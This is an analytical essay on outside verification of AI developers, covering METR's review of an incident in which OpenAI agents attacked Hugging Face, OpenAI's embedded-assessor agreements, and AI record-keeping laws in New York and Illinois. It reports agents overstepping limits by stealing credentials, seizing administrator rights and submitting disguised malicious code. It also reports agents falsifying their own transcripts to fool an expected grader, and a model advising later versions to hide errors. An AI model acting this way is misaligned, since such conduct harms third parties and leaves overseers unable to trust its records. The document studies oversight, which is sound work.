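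The board may also have lost messages. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The reviewers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy much. But they had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

The reviewers had almost nothing to check from before 7 July. OpenAI had replaced the system on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. The reviewers saw one transcript from that period, in which an agent gained administrator rights on 26 June and came across an earlier message board. To cover the next ten days, they had only OpenAI's attestation that no critical steps were missing.

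### Records that the agents falsified

The agents falsified small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. They wrote in their reasoning that they expected an automatic grader to read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check.

All the falsified passages that the reviewers found were short, obvious tests. The count of them is a minimum, because the scan that produced it missed at least one case that the reviewers had found another way, and more ambitious falsification would be harder to detect. METR argues that these tests are far simpler than falsification that hides all trace of itself, so if the latter had occurred, a search should have found some cases in between. This argument is a good reason to think that most of the transcripts are broadly accurate, but it is weaker for any particular passage, and it doesn't apply to the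 days after 13 July, when agents got further into OpenAI's systems.

Many agents also wanted to change earlier entries in their transcripts. The reviewers found no case in which one succeeded, though they can't rule it out.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the reviewers noticed no sign that it had. Even if the attestation is true, the 96 transcripts were still partly false, and OpenAI's staff could have handed them over in good faith without knowing. A developer's honest attestation can establish that a verifier has the same file as the developer, but not that the file's contents are true.

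People falsified the records at Able Laboratories, but at OpenAI the systems under test were able to write false entries in the record of their own test. Even a trustworthy developer's record of a test could therefore contain false entries.

An append-only log would not have helped much, because the agents falsified the transcripts during the run, before there was a finished file to protect.

A second record, kept where the agents can't reach it, would be more useful. Hugging Face had one because its own systems recorded the attack. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR compared the transcripts with Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. Hugging Face reports that it shut them out on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access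 at that time. Comparing individual actions would test the transcripts more strongly, but METR doesn't describe doing so.

Reviewers could also check the transcripts against the agents' private reasoning. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify this reasoning, and they often wrote openly in it about their attempts to change the rest of the transcript. Without it, a reviewer would have had more trouble recognising the false parts. OpenAI gave METR the full reasoning, whereas many outside testers receive only a summary or nothing. This check will stop working if future models learn to disguise their reasoning too.

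The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Most of these tests came from stretches with many known times, so the estimates may be less accurate where known times are sparse. If the original log had recorded a time for every action, the reviewers could have spent the time they used for this work on studying the agents' behaviour.

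### GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reader

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them, compared with about two years for UK AISI's archive.

The reviewers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 scans over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, and had more copies of Sol investigate the results and write them up. METR estimates that the review used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. That is about $300 per transcript, compared with about 33 pence per transcript when UK AISI scanned failed hacking attempts for a single feature.

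Sol's safeguards against misuse in hacking were another obstacle until OpenAI let the reviewers use the model without them. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An outside group with its own budget and an ordinary account could hardly have done the same work in six days.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another copy of Sol reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Greenblatt writes that the AI readers' work was often overconfident or hard to understand.

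The reviewers checked the most important claims by hand but could not check everything this way. For some of the 12 scans, they didn't have time to read much of the analysis. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Using Sol to review the transcripts also created a conflict of interest, or something close to one. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents' activity in the incident, so it was reporting partly on misconduct by other copies of itself. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

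In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers asked another AI reader to re-examine the case, and it suggested that the first reader might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

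METR noticed no case in which Sol lied, but doubts that it would have detected one. Greenblatt thinks the reviewers had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage. But excessive sympathy is enough to distort a report, and the example above suggests that a second opinion from a similar model may not correct the distortion. METR names only OpenAI models as its readers. A model from another company might have had different blind spots, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send its models' private reasoning to a competitor.

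These problems affect some of the findings far more than others.

| Finding | Main evidence | How far Sol's errors could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files | Counts based on fixed text patterns | Little, though Sol helped to write the patterns |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | A scan by Sol | The number could change, but hardly the conclusion that hundreds took part |
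| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified parts | A scan by Sol, with follow-up | The true number is probably higher |
| Most agents wanted to learn how the grader worked | Sol's labels for 100 agents, which the reviewers had no time to check closely | The split between motives could shift |
| Agents rarely thought about deceiving people | A scan by Sol | A sympathetic reader could produce the same result |

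Sol's reading matters most for the last two rows. Before the review, the usual explanation was that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The reviewers concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to make their success look legitimate. The agents' messages support this well. But the older explanation is not entirely wrong, because Sol detected an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89 of the 100 agents and counted it as the main motive of roughly 30%.

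METR defends its use of AI readers by saying, correctly, that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without them. Sol could find a few revealing passages among a billion words, and a person could then check them. The reviewers could not use the same method to check Sol's reports that something was absent.

### The missing model

About 95% of the activity in the incident came from an internal research model that METR calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The reviewers could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

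The reviewers could not answer some questions from transcripts alone. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and the reviewers believe this made agents more likely to cheat. To test this, they would have had to give the same model similar but solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. They would also have needed access to the model to find out whether it would do something worse under other conditions.

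In July, before its review began, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's summary of the proposal is a useful standard for judging what the reviewers received.

| Access that METR proposed | Access in the Hugging Face review |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on one board in one week |
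| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, plus time for writing |

Encrypting the model may have been a sensible precaution given what it had just done, but the model still exists, and OpenAI could in principle let reviewers test a copy under strict isolation. Until it does, the only evidence of how HPIM behaved is the records, some of which HPIM's agents falsified.

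### Scope, dates and redactions

Critics of the review object first to the period it covered. OpenAI set that period at 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI's presentation at a security conference, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The reviewers could not examine this earlier or later activity. OpenAI says it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. That is a sensible limit for a report about Hugging Face, but a report on how the behaviour began and how far it went would need to cover a longer period.

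The review was limited to the seven questions, which did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would help. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The reviewers had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the text except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI had included more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how HPIM had been trained and how often the agents' sandboxes restarted.

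The reviewers state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Their assurance is more credible than the same one from OpenAI because they wrote it after seeing the material, but readers still have to trust it.

Critics also doubt that reviewers can be independent if the developer decides whether to invite them again. METR took no payment beyond the free credits, but its reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

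The reviewers respond to critics by saying that OpenAI was forthcoming. It answered the reviewers' questions, gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the raw reasoning, and widened their access when they showed it was too narrow. METR calls the review "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind.

The critics are right that the report can't explain the incident from beginning to end, but without the extra access the falsified records might never have come to light. The order of events also suggests that the completeness check helped prompt OpenAI to offer more data. OpenAI had chosen on 3 August to go ahead without the broader data, and it offered a fuller set only after the reviewers had shown that most of the activity was missing. A draft that merely called the data "limited" might not have had the same effect.

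The review is limited as a precedent because every improvement in access depended on OpenAI's consent. Future reviewers can cite the 1,300 transcripts when they ask for data, but another developer could still offer them two days and a selected set of 80 transcripts, as OpenAI did at first.

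## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models using some of its internal records and systems. They are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether AI models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models as they run). The assessments are meant to cover ordinary training and internal use, and one will last four months, whereas the August review covered one incident in six days on site.

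An *embedded assessor* is a verifier who works inside a developer under an access agreement. This brings the assessor closer to the records, but OpenAI still decides much of what the four assessors will see.

### Four assignments

Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In his newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four assignments and further terms from Apollo, and criticises them.

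The assignments mostly concern *alignment*, or whether a model does what its developer intends. Some involve reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and software rewards good results. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix problems? |
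| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear |
| Records | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Who selects them | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | METR, within one run and the agreed access | OpenAI | Unclear |
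| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | Findings, but none about internal-only models | "Learnings and findings" |

The six-week figure and the limit on Transluce's publications come from Mowshowitz's commentary, not from the passages he quotes.

Apollo's team of six will look for *subversion*, attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms its developer uses to control it or a later model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives a possible example. OpenAI reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users.

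Apollo had a large part in choosing its own question. Six weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues building more advanced models:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- No model has attempted it during the company's internal use.
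- The company would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI adopted almost the same four claims for the pilot.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and keep adjusting its searches and experiments. It can also query checkpoints from the run, whereas in August the reviewers couldn't query the main model. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

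Goodfire's assignment is closer to consulting than to verification. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings, which they will use to improve safety. The work may be useful, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI's claims unless Goodfire publishes enough for them to judge those claims.

### What the agreed scope leaves out

Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, and records of reinforcement learning that include the models' reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI provides these only for agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. Even within that scope, it may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data is unfavourable.

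That promise doesn't cover evidence outside the agreement's scope. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical hacking test signs an agreement covering only the period from the start of the third run. It can then hand over all 300 transcripts without withholding anything. The assessor would confirm the 60% score and never learn of the 70% score in the abandoned second run.

Apollo's four claims depend to different degrees on what OpenAI chooses to provide. Apollo can check whether tests provoke subversion by writing its own tests and running them on the checkpoints, so it relies on OpenAI mainly to provide the right models. Apollo could check whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning by planting known examples and counting how many the monitors catch. The claim about training is harder to check, because Apollo can examine only the parts of training for which it receives records.

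The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use is the hardest to verify, because it covers every session in the company. Apollo's access includes "flagged behaviors", which are the ones OpenAI's monitoring has already noticed, so they won't include any kind of subversion the monitoring misses. The monitoring did not alert OpenAI's staff during the attack on Hugging Face, so a review of alerts from those days could have missed the whole incident.

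The scope may have become narrower since November. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's Alex Meinke said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't specify where Meinke made the remark or include a reply from OpenAI. If the account is right, Apollo could reach a sound conclusion about that part of the training, but not about OpenAI's models in general.

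### Redacted evidence

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for its rights to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

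A finding can therefore become public without the evidence for it. Suppose Apollo discovers that a reward in a training run taught a model to hide its mistakes. The reward's design is the best evidence for this finding, but it is probably also a trade secret. After redaction, the report might contain only the sentence "One reward encouraged the model to conceal mistakes", and other researchers couldn't check whether the reward had that effect.

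A detail can also be both confidential and embarrassing, and the rule against redacting a finding "simply" because it is unfavourable doesn't settle such cases. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Removing the design of the reward but leaving the numbers could limit what readers lose. If a report showed that the model hid its mistakes in 140 of 200 attempts with the reward and 10 of 200 without it, readers could judge the size of the effect without learning how to copy the training method.

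### When OpenAI refuses an attestation

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to switch off a monitor in May. Apollo finds no record of this and asks OpenAI to attest to it, but OpenAI declines. Apollo can then report that it couldn't reach a conclusion about internal use because OpenAI wouldn't provide an attestation, but it presumably can't repeat what the engineer said.

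The refusal doesn't prove that the engineer was right, because an honest company would also refuse if the engineer was wrong or if it couldn't find out. It might also refuse to attest to a true statement because the details are confidential or its lawyers fear a lawsuit. It could even refuse to attest to good news, such as an engineer's assurance that a monitor had never failed, if it had no way to check.

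A calculation shows how much a refusal should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader initially sees a 10% chance of a serious hidden problem. An employee has a 60% chance of mentioning the problem to Apollo if it exists, and a 10% chance of wrongly reporting one if it doesn't. Suppose also that Apollo can't independently prove either kind of statement, and that OpenAI never attests to a false one.

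| Share of true statements that OpenAI refuses to attest | Chance of a serious problem, given a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 100% | 40% |

At 50%, for example, the chance of a problem followed by a refusal is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3%, and the chance of a false report followed by a refusal is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. So 3 of every 12 refusals, or 25%, involve a real problem.

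By itself, the employee's statement would raise the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 10% to 40%. The company always refuses to attest to false statements, so a refusal then lowers the estimate, unless the company refuses everything. A reader who learns only of the refusal should usually become more worried than before, but not certain that there is a problem.

Apollo could publish how many attestations it requested. If OpenAI attested to 18 of 20 statements, it refused to attest to at most 10% of the true ones, but if it attested to only two, it may have refused as many as 90%. The total can still mislead, because a company might attest to harmless statements and refuse the few that matter. Apollo should also say which of its four claims each refusal affects. Readers should treat an affected claim as unverified, whatever OpenAI has said about it elsewhere.

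If OpenAI gives an attestation, it becomes formally responsible for the statement and so has a reason to be careful. But Apollo may still not have seen the underlying record.

### From September's pledges to November's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside reviewers to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters reports that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised assessors "employee-like access" on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

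On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the claim that it sought significant control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment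 on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported this, the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Reuters doesn't say whether Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm. If Anthropic does, it could reserve the right to approve Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

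OpenAI's November terms come closer to meeting its September promise on publication than its promise on access. Apollo decides its own conclusions and may describe what OpenAI removed or refused. In June, by contrast, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But if Transluce really can't publish results about internal-only models, it lacks editorial independence on the models that outsiders know least about.

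OpenAI has kept its promise of employee-like access less fully. OpenAI employees can ordinarily talk to colleagues without the company choosing which ones. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the US network NPR, states that if employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved contact the assessor Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

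OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is an easier standard to meet because it lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't say how to carry it out.

### Why OpenAI limits access

Training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and assessors may later work for its competitors. Reuters reports that both companies, which are seeking valuations of more than a trillion dollars, fear leaks. The negotiators discussed having staff observe the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures are intrusive, but they could let a company show assessors more than it would otherwise risk.

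Security is also a reason to limit assessors' access. Someone who stole an unreleased model could use it for attacks, and someone who stole a description of its monitoring could learn how to avoid detection. Each additional person with access is another possible target for hackers, even if that person is trustworthy. OpenAI might reasonably keep the most sensitive files on its own computers and require assessors to work on those computers.

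Staff privacy is also a good reason not to give outsiders all of Slack. Employees discuss illnesses, salaries and colleagues in internal messages, and may stop writing frankly if they think outsiders will read everything. This justifies leaving out personal channels, or supervising assessors while they search technical channels, but not excluding every discussion of a failed test.

The attestation rule protects staff as well as OpenAI. An engineer may repeat a rumour or misremember a number, and a published remark could identify the speaker, so asking for confirmation before publication is a normal precaution. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some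 of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

### What critics object to

The critics' main concern is that OpenAI can hide a problem without lying. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who doesn't know about an abandoned test can't ask for its log, but an engineer who worked on it can mention it informally. If assessors have to notify OpenAI before speaking with the engineer, the engineer may decide not to approach them.

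Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised much more. He asked colleagues why and, by his account, nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, another former OpenAI researcher, had been the company's technical contact for the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors actually have an employee's access and aren't just hired for one specific job.

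OpenAI had fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Balesni and Korbak have a grievance against the company, which could bias their criticism. But they also know more than most critics about how OpenAI treats outside reviewers, and the published terms support their main claim, that the assessors don't have employee-like access. Mowshowitz argues that the dismissals, even if justified, could make remaining staff more cautious with the assessors.

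Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the article's claims are worth checking against the terms of the agreements. A security check on people who will handle unreleased models is reasonable, but a right to reject someone for any reason would be a problem because it would let OpenAI exclude its harshest critics.

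Critics worry that assessors will censor themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. The METR and Redwood reviewers had acknowledged a similar pressure in August. In September, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation in a letter that more than 200 researchers have since signed.

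Despite his criticisms, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a voluntary first step. This seems right, particularly for METR and Apollo, which can query unreleased models and read training records that outsiders would normally never see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this access matters because traditional outside testing examined the final model shortly before release, so it couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

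### How much the assessors take on trust

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which give a rough way to compare these agreements with a full audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the proposal as the founding framework of AVERI, an institute led by Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Comparison with the November agreements |
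|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of what the company says about itself | All but perhaps Goodfire's go further on some points |
| 2 | That samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Apollo and METR come close, within narrow scopes |
| 3 | That nobody has secretly altered the records, since tamper-revealing logs across the company appear only at level 4 | None |
| 4 | Mainly the verification technology itself | None |

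Apollo's agreement appears to fall between levels 1 and 2. Apollo will read internal records and run its own tests, so it doesn't have to accept OpenAI's conclusions without checking them. But it has to assume that the agreed models, periods and staff represent the company fairly. The quoted terms for the four assessors also don't mention the computing records that a level 2 audit would include.

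METR has more freedom to choose its own evidence than Apollo, but only within one run. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's tests are, which can expose weaknesses that a reader of the scores would miss. Transluce's six weeks and limited publication rights put it closer to level 1. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although Brundage and colleagues include a company's practices in their definition of an audit.

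Another proposal from January 2026 grades access instead of trust, based on how deeply evaluators can examine the model, how much information they receive about it and how long they have. At AL1, the lowest level, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs ("black-box" access), and they receive minimal information about the model. At AL2, they can see or change some of what is normally hidden ("grey-box" access) and receive substantial information. At AL3, they have access to the model's internal workings ("white-box" access) and receive comprehensive information.

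This taxonomy was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, so it fits the November agreements only loosely. Apollo and METR seem closest to AL2, because they can query unreleased checkpoints and read training records. Goodfire may have white-box access, since its method involves analysing a model's internals. If so, it would have the deepest model access of the four assessors, though its assignment has the least to do with verifying OpenAI's claims.

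The taxonomy's grades also don't account for who chose the model. An assessor with AL3 access to one checkpoint that the developer picked may understand that checkpoint fully but have no information about the previous one.

### Ways to reduce the developer's selection

An assessor can get better evidence by choosing the samples itself. OpenAI could first make a numbered list of all internal sessions in a given month and commit to it by publishing its hash. Apollo would then draw 300 numbers at random and ask for those transcripts. OpenAI couldn't select harmless sessions for the sample, although Apollo would still need to check that the list was complete.

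OpenAI might withhold some of the 300 sampled sessions for security reasons. If it withholds 12 and Apollo finds no subversion in the other 288, the 95% upper bound on the rate of subversion is about 1%, provided the missing sessions are like the rest. But if all 12 contained subversion, the rate in the sample would be 4%. Apollo should report both figures, or at least the number of missing sessions, so that readers can see how much those sessions could change the result.

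Random samples often miss rare events, so assessors also need to write their own searches and run them over a whole archive. METR can already do this within one training run. To protect secrets, OpenAI could run each search on its own computers and give the assessor the total number of matches, followed by a random selection of the matching transcripts.

Assessors also need to query the run register directly. With a read-only account, an assessor of the hypothetical hacking test could search for every run of that test on that model, whatever its status. The assessor would find three runs and could then request the log of the second, but would still need records of computing jobs to check the register. The register could use code names and leave out prompts and training methods, so the trade-secret argument is much weaker here than for source code. The resources listed in OpenAI's announcement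 don't include a register of runs.

The assessors could also publish a numbered list of their requests and OpenAI's answers. In an invented example, Apollo's list might look like this:

| Request | Claim affected | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random internal sessions | No subversion in internal use | 288 provided | Security |
| All rewards used in one stage of training | Training did not reward subversion | Refused | Trade secret |
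| Interview with an engineer who built the monitors | OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning | Granted after three weeks | None needed |
| Register of runs since May | All four | Refused | Outside the agreed scope |

The list should include the requests that OpenAI granted, because readers need to know whether three refusals came from five requests or 40. It can describe the requested material in general terms to avoid revealing what OpenAI withheld. Apollo's right to explain its limits probably covers much of this, but a standard format would let readers compare developers.

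Such a list should begin during the negotiations over scope, before the assessment. Otherwise the assessor may drop a request to secure the agreement, and readers will never learn of it. OpenAI's footnote about METR is a small example of what to publish: METR had proposed a broad survey, and the two sides agreed on one training run. Assessors may still avoid asking for records they expect a company to refuse, especially if they want it to invite them back. Refusals could have more serious consequences under statutory audits, but these four assessors depend on what OpenAI has agreed to provide.

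## Record-keeping duties in New York, Illinois and the European Union

A law can require a developer to keep records and give others access to them, whereas an access agreement depends on the developer's consent. New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws on the most capable AI models. Many of their provisions concern documents that developers must publish, such as a safety policy or a summary of test results. A developer can publish an accurate summary and then delete the logs behind it, so a duty to publish doesn't replace a duty to keep records.

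In the hypothetical hacking test, an engineer stopped a run at 70%, changed the prompt and got the published 60%. One way to compare the laws is to ask whether each would require the developer to keep the log of the stopped run, assuming the developer is large enough for all of them to apply.

### New York's two texts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

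The June version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to record the tests and results used in its safety assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that duty. It repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one from 1 January 2027. The new article's only retention rule concerns redactions. If a developer removes confidential information from a document it must publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The text doesn't specify when the five years begin.

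| | Passed in June 2025 | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Records of tests | Enough detail to replicate the procedure, for deployment plus five years | No duty |
| Safety policy | Publish it; keep an unredacted copy, with dated revisions, for deployment plus five years | Publish it; keep any redacted information for five years |
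| Test results | No duty to publish | Publish summaries with each new model |
| What officials receive | The safety policy, almost unredacted, on request | Regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The public therefore gets a summary of the results without the records a verifier would need to check it. The rule on redactions doesn't help with the abandoned run. If the developer's summary never mentioned the 70%, the developer had nothing to redact, so the rule didn't require it to keep anything.

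The final text prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Publishing the 60% result without mentioning the 70% result might break this prohibition. The state's attorney general would want the log of the abandoned run to prove a violation, but the developer could already have deleted it without breaking the retention rule. The June version also prohibited knowingly misleading omissions, but the final text drops the word "omissions".

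Even the June version might not have required the developer to keep the log. It covered results "used in" an assessment, and the developer could argue that it used only the run it published. The better reading is probably that the 70% result was used too, because the engineer relied on it to decide that the prompt was faulty. But someone who wants to replicate the published test needs the final prompt, not the score from a discarded one. The June version also gave nobody an express right to see the test records. It mentioned third parties only to define how detailed the records had to be, and it gave officials a right of access only to the safety policy.

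The final text also sets no specific penalty for losing records. The violations it does penalize include failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own published safety framework. A large developer that promised in its framework to keep every run would therefore be bound by that promise, though promising less would be legally safer.

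Legislators may not have objected to test records in particular. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity". The amendment addressed this by bringing the Act closer to California's law on frontier models. The June clause on test records was vague, since developers had to record information only "as and when reasonably possible". Legislators could have fixed the clause by listing what to keep, such as prompts, settings, scores and the reason each run ended.

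New York could restore part of the duty without a new law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. It could ask developers to report how many runs they did for each published result, although a developer might argue that the office lacks the power to do so.

### Correcting the summaries

Several published summaries describe a version of the RAISE Act that will not apply. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists a duty to keep replicable test records. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) says developers must keep their safety protocols throughout deployment and for five years afterward. Both duties come from the June text, which was the signed law when Orrick wrote in January 2026, but the amendment has since repealed them.

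The mistake about audits is harder to explain by timing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit, but neither the June text nor the final one requires it. The audit probably comes from an earlier draft. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objects to "annual independent audits" in section 1421(4) of the bill, but in the June text that section covers reporting safety incidents. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* also mentions audit duties, and says the law takes full effect on 1 July 2027 when the correct date is 1 January 2027.

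The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it, and may have been in force until she signed the amendment eight days later. The amendment moved the start to 2027, so those eight days probably don't matter in practice.

### What auditors in Illinois may inspect

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law uses the same revenue threshold as New York's final text. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results.

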